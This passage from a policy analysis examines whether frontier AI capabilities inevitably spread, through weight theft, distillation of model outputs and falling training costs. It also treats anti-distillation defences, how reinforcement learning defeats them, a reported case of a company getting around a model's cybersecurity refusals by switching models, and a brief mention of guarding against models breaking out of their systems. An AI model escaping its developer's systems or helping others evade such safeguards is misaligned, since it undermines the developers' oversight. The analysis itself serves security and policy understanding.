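The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

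Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers it aims to stop. In its February 2026 risk report, it described protections designed to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminals, activists and corporate spies. The protections are not designed to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. In RAND's terms, that is roughly SL3 without its protection against the best-placed insiders.

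According to the commentary, Anthropic wrote more bluntly in the August report that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws.

Other companies describe their security in ways that are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 calls for a "Security Level 2+" against misuse risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the document, describes this as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logging and approval by more than one person. These measures are sensible, but an outsider can't tell from the list which attackers they would stop.

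All of this falls short of what Anthropic itself recommends for the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy names SL4 in that recommendation.

A company's own security may not be enough to protect its model weights, because they are often stored on other companies' computers. Anthropic, for instance, offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, argues that weights can be no safer than the company hosting them. It therefore concludes that Anthropic probably broke an earlier promise to withstand corporate spies, because the promise also covered spies at the hosting companies.

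Better security is possible, but it takes staff and time away from product work. In early April 2026, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The company now also has to guard against its own models breaking out of its systems.

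As companies check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. The August report lists this among the reasons protecting weights will get harder, along with the spread of models across more data centres. This supports the rising-cost reading of the argument, at least for companies that face state adversaries.

### A file is not yet a working model

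The main objection to premise 1 is that copying a model's weights gives a person very little if they can't run the model. RAND argues instead that someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's basic design, which they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing an answer in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

That figure is the cost per answer on machines that somebody has already bought, and getting those machines is the harder part. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, less than 4% of the total. But it uses different ones for different tokens, so it needs nearly all its weights in fast memory at once to run at a useful speed.

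Holding K3's 1.56-terabyte file in memory takes at least twelve accelerators such as Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. That leaves a little room for the text the model is working on. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for a proper service. Rounding the weights to fewer digits saved a lot of space with K2-Horizon, but it would save less with K3, whose weights are already stored at four bits each.

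Solaiman and colleagues put the price of eight chips at $200,000 in early 2025, or $25,000 each. At that price, twelve chips would cost $300,000 and 64 would cost $1.6 million, not including servers, networking and electricity. These are rough estimates, because prices have changed since then and differ between chips. But either sum is clearly too much for nearly all individuals and easily affordable for a medium-sized company.

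Renting the chips lowers the barrier a good deal. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 12 chips would cost about $860 a day and 64 about $4,600, so a criminal gang could afford either for a week. The data centre can ask for identification and close the account. This is a form of access control, but the data centre exercises it, not the model's developer. It is also unreliable, because there are many data centres and their owners may not know which models customers are running.

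Smaller models are even easier to run, and a mid-sized K2-Horizon already runs on a desktop Mac. But they are less capable, so they weaken the objection only if models that small can have a dangerous capability.

The cost of hardware therefore keeps people acting alone from running a published model like K3, at least for now. It is much less of an obstacle to the people most likely to steal a closed model. An attacker who can get past a leading company's defences probably works for a state, which probably has the chips or can get them.

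LLaMA reached the public because someone chose to post it online, but a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, much as people hoarded their secret copies of Unix. The theft would give one more government a powerful model, which could be very dangerous, but it would not make the public any more likely to get it.

Premise 1 is therefore true of weights that are already public. Anyone can copy them, and no law or company can reliably get them back. But it doesn't follow that a closed model's weights will become public. That happens only if the developer publishes them, or if someone takes them and then decides to share them.

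## Training a new model on another model's outputs

A developer can keep a closed model's weights on its own machines, but it has to send customers the answers they pay for. Each answer is also the kind of example developers use to train models. Under premise 2, a rival can use these examples to give its own model much of the same ability without access to the weights.

### How distillation works

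A rival needs a model of its own, the student, and prompts such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. It sends the prompts to a more capable model, the teacher, and saves the answers. Then it trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time, as a developer trains a new model to predict text from the web.

Training adjusts the student's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For one answer, the loss is

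L(φ) = −(1/N) Σₜ log S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; φ)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, N is the number of tokens in the answer, and φ stands for the student's weights. S is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's actual token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens, and the sum runs over all N positions. If the student gives every one of these tokens a probability of 1, the loss is zero. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), a paper on hindering imitation, assumes that an imitator would use this standard objective.

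A developer distilling its own model has an advantage, because it can see the probabilities behind each token. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained students on such probabilities in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). For a language model, the loss then becomes

L(φ) = −(1/N) Σₜ Σᵥ T(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log S(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; φ)

where T is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, and the second sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher has written "The patient has a" and gives "fever" 70%, "cough" 20% and "rash" 10%. With the probabilities, the student learns about all three words from one example.

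An outsider who sees only the teacher model's text can't train a student directly on the teacher's probabilities. But if the provider picks words in proportion to those probabilities, the loss on the text equals, on average, the loss on the full probabilities, so enough answers will teach the student the same thing. If the provider hides the probabilities, a rival can still learn from the answers but has to collect more of them.

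Hiding the model's reasoning deprives a student model of more. Newer models write out long chains of intermediate steps, called reasoning traces, before they answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) includes this example: if a forest has 6 jaguars, and each jaguar eats 5 snakes, each snake eats 3 birds and each bird eats 12 beetles, how many beetles are eaten each day? A student model learns very little from the answer alone, 1,080, but a trace that goes from 6 jaguars to 30 snakes, 90 birds and 1,080 beetles shows it a method that also works on other problems.

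A teacher model can also grade the student model's own answers. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a small model that scored 55.0% on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, after training on larger models' answers. Its score rose to 74.4% after further training on its own answers, which were graded using a teacher's probabilities. Outsiders can't see a closed model's probabilities, but they can ask it to grade answers in words. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude this way.

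### What the imitation experiments found

Alpaca, a Stanford model built on Meta's LLaMA, was the first imitation of a commercial chatbot to attract much attention. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (*Alpaca*, 2023) started with 175 tasks written by people and had an OpenAI model generate 52,000 tasks with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on these cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

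*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such comparisons could be trusted. The team fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT. Paid raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but tests with known right answers gave a very different result. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 20% before imitation training to 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The model had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual knowledge.

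Narrow imitation worked much better. The same model scored 27% after the team trained it on several thousand ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test. The team also found that starting from a larger model helped more than adding imitation data, and concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of using imitation as a shortcut.

Two projects published in January 2025 made distillation look far more powerful. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written, and saved the reasoning that a Google model produced for each. Fine-tuning an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam. The fine-tuned model solved 15, or 17 when the team made it reason for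 longer. Training on all 59,000 examples raised the score only to 16, while training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave 11. One exam of 30 problems is a small test, but the improvement over the original model is too large to be an accident.

DeepSeek used many more examples. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it reported fine-tuning six smaller models on about 800,000, most of them containing reasoning from its own R1 model. The 32-billion-weight version scored 72.6% on the same exam, close to R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained a model of that size by reinforcement learning alone, the same scored trial and error used to train K2-Horizon, but that model scored only 47.0%.

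Much of the difference between 2023 and 2025 comes from the student models. Alibaba had already trained its models on trillions of tokens, including much mathematics, and the s1 team suspects that their 1,000 examples mainly taught the model to use abilities it already had. LLaMA had fewer such abilities to draw on. The training data also changed, from short chat answers to long reasoning that shows how to check a step or go back after a mistake. The later tests were mostly mathematics, where one method solves many problems, whereas learning one country's capital doesn't help a model name another's.

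These results may not apply to every dangerous capability. A skill that depends on reasoning through a problem and checking the result, such as finding software flaws, looks easier to distil than one that depends on thousands of obscure facts. Either way, the imitator needs to start with a good model.

More recent work suggests that distillation is most useful as a first step. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same mathematics questions in several ways. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, unlike in DeepSeek's experiment, perhaps because the teacher model was much weaker than DeepSeek's R1. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

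They explain this by counting how often a model solves a problem over many attempts. Distillation increases the number of problems that the student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes success more reliable. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. With eight attempts per problem, reinforcement learning will almost never have a success to reinforce. If distillation raises the rate to one in 20, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is about a third.

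This makes distillation more useful to a company with plenty of chips than to someone without them. A student can also outperform its teacher at some tasks, because the second stage rewards correct answers, including ones the teacher would not have given.

### The accusations of 2026

American officials and companies have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models since early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. DeepSeek later disputed that it had built R1 this way.

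The accusations became more specific in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It traced the accounts through IP addresses and other technical data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a memo to a congressional committee, and Mahmood cited the memo in testimony to the same committee in April. Google also disclosed an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

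In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies, several of them much larger than before.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
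| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | – | No figure |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, showed them Claude's replies, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors.

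Alibaba's total of 151 million exchanges is almost 190 times the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek needed for its small R1 models. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, roughly as much as all the demonstrations in the final stage of K2-Horizon's training. But many of the exchanges were not training examples, since the companies also used Claude to grade answers, clean up data and write software.

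The dispute over Kimi K3 began in July, within days of its launch. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some drew attention to K3's technical innovations (quoted in Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

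Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, responded to a White House official's accusation that Kimi had copied from Anthropic. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and added sarcastically that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a new frontier model in 15 days. Wallstreetcn reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

This is a good argument against the claim that K3 as a whole is a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from Fable. The final stage of K2-Horizon's training took only 13.3 days, and a company could add answers from a rival's model at that stage. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for much longer, as Anthropic described in its September report. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot's requests went mostly to Claude Opus models, and it mentioned attempts on Fable only in connection with Z.ai.

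The American government nevertheless repeated the claim that month. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) state that Moonshot took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish, but parts of their document are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model. But R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The document also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to use.

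Chinese companies very likely queried American models on a huge scale, since Anthropic has given detailed accounts of several campaigns. The public evidence for the claim about Fable and K3 is much weaker.

Governments have mostly responded with accusations and advice. A White House memo in April described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", and PC Gamer reports that the government planned to share information with American companies and help them coordinate. The Chinese embassy called the accusation pure slander. The September advisory, which has no legal force in the United States or China, recommends that companies watch for suspicious accounts, exchange intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

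### How much of the progress comes from distillation

No one has published a convincing measurement of how much of open-weight models' capability comes from distillation. The three agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, but they infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. The number of requests a company made reflects its effort but doesn't measure how much its model improved.

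Anthropic wrote in February that the rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. In September it said its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies had collected, but it gave no figures. Anthropic also has an interest in this claim, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation leads people to mistake Chinese progress for evidence against those controls.

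A proper test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with a rival's answers and one without, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues did something close to this with a model of 3 billion weights, and the copy trained on a teacher model's reasoning did clearly better in mathematics. Only the accused companies could run the test on their own largest models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

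Even that test wouldn't show how much time a company saved by using Claude's answers, which is what matters for the spread of AI. Without them, the company could have paid people to write examples or had its own earlier models generate them. Nobody has measured how much longer that would have taken either.

Kratsios expects the advantage from distillation to shrink. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argues that companies that rely on distillation will be in a weak position as detection improves. His prediction depends on how well the defences work.

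### Hiding the reasoning and altering the answers

The companies' most common defence is to hide the reasoning trace and show the customer a summary. This gives a rival less to copy, but Javaheri and colleagues found that it protects less than it seems to. They had a weak model fill in the missing steps from the summary and the final answer, then trained a student on the result. At first the student did worse than one trained on the full traces, but after reinforcement learning the two were about equally good.

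Summaries from small closed models by Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar results. All the tests used small student models and mathematics, so the results may not carry over to frontier models or to long programming tasks. Still, the reconstructed steps only have to be good enough for the student to improve by training on them, even if they don't match what the closed model actually did.

A provider could also change the text to make it bad training material. Antidistillation sampling, the method of Savani and colleagues, does this as the teacher writes. The provider picks a small model of its own, the proxy, to stand in for the unknown student. For each possible next token, it estimates how much the proxy would get worse at some task, such as mathematics, if it trained on that token. Then it chooses the token with a probability proportional to

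exp( log T(v) / τ + λ Δ(v) )

where T(v) is the teacher's normal probability for token v and Δ(v) is the estimated harm to the proxy. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and λ sets how much weight the harm gets. With λ at zero, the teacher writes normally.

Calculating Δ directly would require a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. Instead, the team calculates once which small change to the proxy's weights would make it worse at the task, and keeps a second copy of the proxy with that change. If the worsened copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would harm performance on the task. The provider therefore needs only two extra runs of a small model for each token it generates.

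In one test, a teacher model that still solved 70% of the problems produced traces that made the student model perform worse than if it had never trained on them. Simply making the teacher's writing more random had the same effect only after the teacher's score fell to 20%.

The traces themselves are less encouraging. In one example at about 70% accuracy, the model has to calculate a painter's sales. It repeats the word "fiber" and writes that its job is to provide a type of computer request, then solves the problem correctly. Paying customers would not tolerate such irrelevant text for long.

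Javaheri and colleagues then tested the method against an imitator who continues training, using three strengths that lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students from the two weaker settings were almost as good as a student trained on normal answers, and better than one that had never used the teacher. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, mainly because the teacher had become so bad.

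Other researchers have tried rewriting the trace after the model finishes it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) aims to keep the text readable and informative while making it harder to learn from. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports cutting students' scores on a general knowledge test to about 10%, close to random guessing. But Javaheri and colleagues write that all the earlier studies they know of stopped before reinforcement learning.

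All these methods have the same problem, because a clear explanation helps an imitator for the same reasons it helps a customer. For example, a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and training a student model to write proofs requires those same steps.

### Checking who is asking

Limits on the number of requests are less effective when the requests are spread across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged fewer than 700 per account. In another case, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account made fewer than six requests a day. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop most ordinary customers.

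Providers therefore have to detect when many accounts belong to the same campaign. Anthropic uses software to look for coordinated activity, and it can demand proof of identity from users it suspects. These measures make a campaign harder to run and sometimes catch one early. Anthropic found MiniMax's first campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But when Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

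Identity checks also can't do much if an app or a reseller records honest customers' conversations with a model and sells the transcripts, because the laboratory that buys them never needs an account. A narrow project may need very little data, and a single customer could request the 1,000 examples used for s1 without looking unusual.

Refusing certain requests has worked better in at least one case. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to use Fable to improve its own model's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. The safeguards largely protected Fable's cybersecurity skills, but refusals can keep a capability from spreading only if every other provider of a similar model is equally strict.

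Blocking a subject may also not be enough. Anthropic says that in its research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biology or cybersecurity tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves a model at almost everything. Without published figures, it is hard to know how strong the effect is, but it fits the s1 experiment, in which training on a small amount of good reasoning brought out abilities the student already had. The student also doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards.

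Withholding the capability from public sale is the surest protection against distillation. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to everyone, while rivals were sending its public models millions of requests. Some attempts may have gone undetected, but a company with a few hundred known customers can monitor each customer far more closely than one with millions.

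A developer that sells wide access can therefore expect to keep its exact model to itself, and perhaps a few narrow skills that it refuses to provide, but it can't count on keeping the general abilities that make the model worth buying. Only other developers with a strong model, many chips and the staff to train it gain these abilities directly. Everyone else gets them only if one of those developers publishes its weights.

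## The falling cost of a given capability and the lag of open-weight models

Premise 3 is that a given capability gets cheaper to rebuild over time, even for a company that hasn't stolen weights or copied another model's answers.

### Two reasons the cost falls

Better hardware and better algorithms both make an old capability cheaper to reproduce, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. Researchers also found ways to get the same result with less computation. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the computation needed to train a program to 93% accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

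The two gains multiply. In the paper's notation, an investment of *i* dollars buys f_h(*i*) operations, and the algorithm turns those into performance *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)). At the rates above, the cost of the ImageNet program would halve about every six and a half months. The actual cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving roughly every six months. Language models became cheaper to train at a similar pace. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

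Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. Suppose one company can spend $100 million on training and another only $7 million. In a couple of years the smaller company may be able to build what the larger one has today, but by then the larger company's $100 million will buy something better. Leading companies have also raised their budgets faster than everyone else, which widens their lead.

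The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer gain much by spending more. Misuse likewise requires a fixed level of capability, which smaller developers eventually reach through the access effect. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to spread from there.

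### What a $100 million model costs to match later

A short formula combines the two gains:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/a) × 2^(−t/h)

Here C₀ is the original cost of the training compute, and C(t) is the cost of matching the model t months later. Every *a* months, better algorithms halve the compute needed, and every *h* months, better hardware halves the price of compute.

With *a* = 8 and *h* = 30, matching a model that cost $100 million costs about $7 million after two years and about $500,000 after four. In the first two years, better algorithms halve the compute needed three times, to an eighth of the original amount, and better hardware cuts the price of each unit of compute to about 57% of its original level.

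The exact rate of hardware improvement matters little. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an improvement of about 1.3 times a year, which is fairly close to hardware costs halving every 30 months. If they halved every 24 months instead, the two-year cost would be about $6 million.

The eight-month figure for algorithms matters much more. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli gives the result as 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval alone puts the cost after two years anywhere between $1.4 million and $18 million.

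Some newer estimates are faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in a generation share a training recipe, so the differences between them show how much compute adds by itself. The team subtracted that effect from the progress of leading models and credited the rest to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the range runs from no fall to fiftyfold.

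Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He added that his guess might vary from day to day.

Researchers who ran their own experiments, rather than comparing models companies had already built, found slower rates of improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for an improvement of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using a typical published recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found an improvement of 1.57 times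 a year, most of it from better text.

The table shows what each estimate implies for the $100 million model, always with *h* = 30.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 18 months | $23 million | 6.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | $13 million | 4.5 years |
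| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months | $7 million | 3.5 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | $1.6 million | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10-fold | 3.6 months | $600,000 | 1.8 years |

All the estimates imply that the cost is falling fast enough to matter within a few years. But the difference between two years and six is large for a government that wants to know how long it has before many more companies can build something dangerous.

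The fastest estimates are open to doubt because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so the researchers have to estimate it, and because developers can tune a model to do well on tests. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer design a million times more efficient. He finds that hard to believe given how similar the two designs are, and thinks much of the improvement came from better training data.

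Some of that data comes from other models. Ho mentions DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities for 3% of the training compute. That saving was possible only because someone had already trained the larger model. Part of the measured fall in cost may therefore benefit only developers who can copy from a leading model, which makes it poor evidence that they could have rebuilt the capability independently.

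The formula also accounts only for compute. Pilz and colleagues note that training a model on a large cluster takes talented engineers, and someone with $7 million for chips may not be able to hire them.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A more basic objection is that many algorithmic gains may benefit only developers who already have a lot of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example in which a new method is twice as efficient as the old one in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations but a thousand times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

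Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by training small language models of several designs. The most important comparison was between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap widened as the models grew, and the team calculated that it would be about 350-fold at the scale of leading models in 2023.

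A second large gain, which the team put at 3.7-fold at that scale, came from learning how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Counted in doublings, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement the team could account for. The many smaller refinements they tested added up to less than tenfold. For a tiny model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain the team expects from hardware over ten years.

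This weakens premise 3 in two ways. Developers with little compute gained much less from better algorithms than the headline rates suggest. The past rate may also be a poor guide to the future, because a model trained in 2026 already uses the Transformer, so a follower can't save money by switching to it. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate depends heavily on the starting point. The efficiency of the newest designs relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year as training runs grow, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at about double.

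The evidence for the objection also has weaknesses. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Ho calls it heroic to extrapolate from there across five orders of magnitude. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already checked their historical data for gains that grow with scale and judged the effect negligible. Their data come from real models but can't separate the causes as cleanly as an experiment can.

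Even if the finding is right, it may reflect where researchers looked more than what is possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large training runs, but suggests this could be because developers kept building larger clusters and wanted methods that suited those clusters. If large clusters became unavailable, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on small ones.

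Newer models suggest that the computation needed to reach a given capability has kept falling since the Transformer was widely adopted. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Z.ai's GLM-4.7, released ten months later, scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index of capability with an estimated 4.4 × 10²⁴ training operations, less than a seventh as many. At that rate, the computation needed would fall elevenfold in a year. However, this is only one pair of models, and distillation may have helped GLM-4.7.

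Premise 3 therefore looks sound for companies that can spend millions of dollars on training, but much less certain for individuals. At the historical rate, the cost of training a model with the capability of a $100 million model would take seven years to fall to $10,000, and at the rate that Patel and Han measured, more than twelve. Nobody knows whether costs can fall that far, so these projections are weak support for the necessity reading.

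The evidence better supports the rising-cost reading. An inspector who now monitors only the clusters that can handle a $100 million training run would, in two years, have to monitor every cluster that can handle a $7 million one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that treaty inspectors would have to monitor a growing amount of hardware or start with a very large amount.

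### From a data centre to a gaming computer

The argument for inherent spread also depends on running costs falling. According to an August 2025 summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights. Stored at four bits each, the weights take up 17.5 gigabytes and fit on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI scores Qwen 3.5 Flash at 144.9, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model of August 2025.

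The small model was at least ten months behind the frontier, not the six months that comparison suggests, because Opus 4.1 was not the best model of its time. OpenAI's o3, on sale since April 2025, scores 147.3. The frontier had also advanced by the time the small model appeared. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from February 2026, scores 156.6, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 that September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

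Prices on hosted services have fallen too. Tadepalli cites a study that measured the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions with open-weight models. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the study found that the price fell about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found an even larger price difference between two models with similar skills. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On the tasks both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task at list prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28. List prices include each company's profit or loss, so the difference in running costs may be smaller.

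So supporters of inherent spread have evidence for the step missing from premise 3. A person with a good gaming computer can run a model that scores close to last year's best on standard tests. But a small model can store fewer obscure facts, so even with equal test scores it may be worse at dangerous work that depends on specialised knowledge.

### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have measured the lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

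| Measurement | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
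| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

Epoch's general measurements use its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The difficulty is that few models take the same tests, and a test that is hard one year is often too easy the next. Ho, Denain and colleagues solved this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. They assume that a model's score on a test is

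score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test gets 50%. The team fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models that never took the same test can then still be compared through others that took tests in common with each.

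Epoch AI first found an average lag of three months on this index. For the period since January 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

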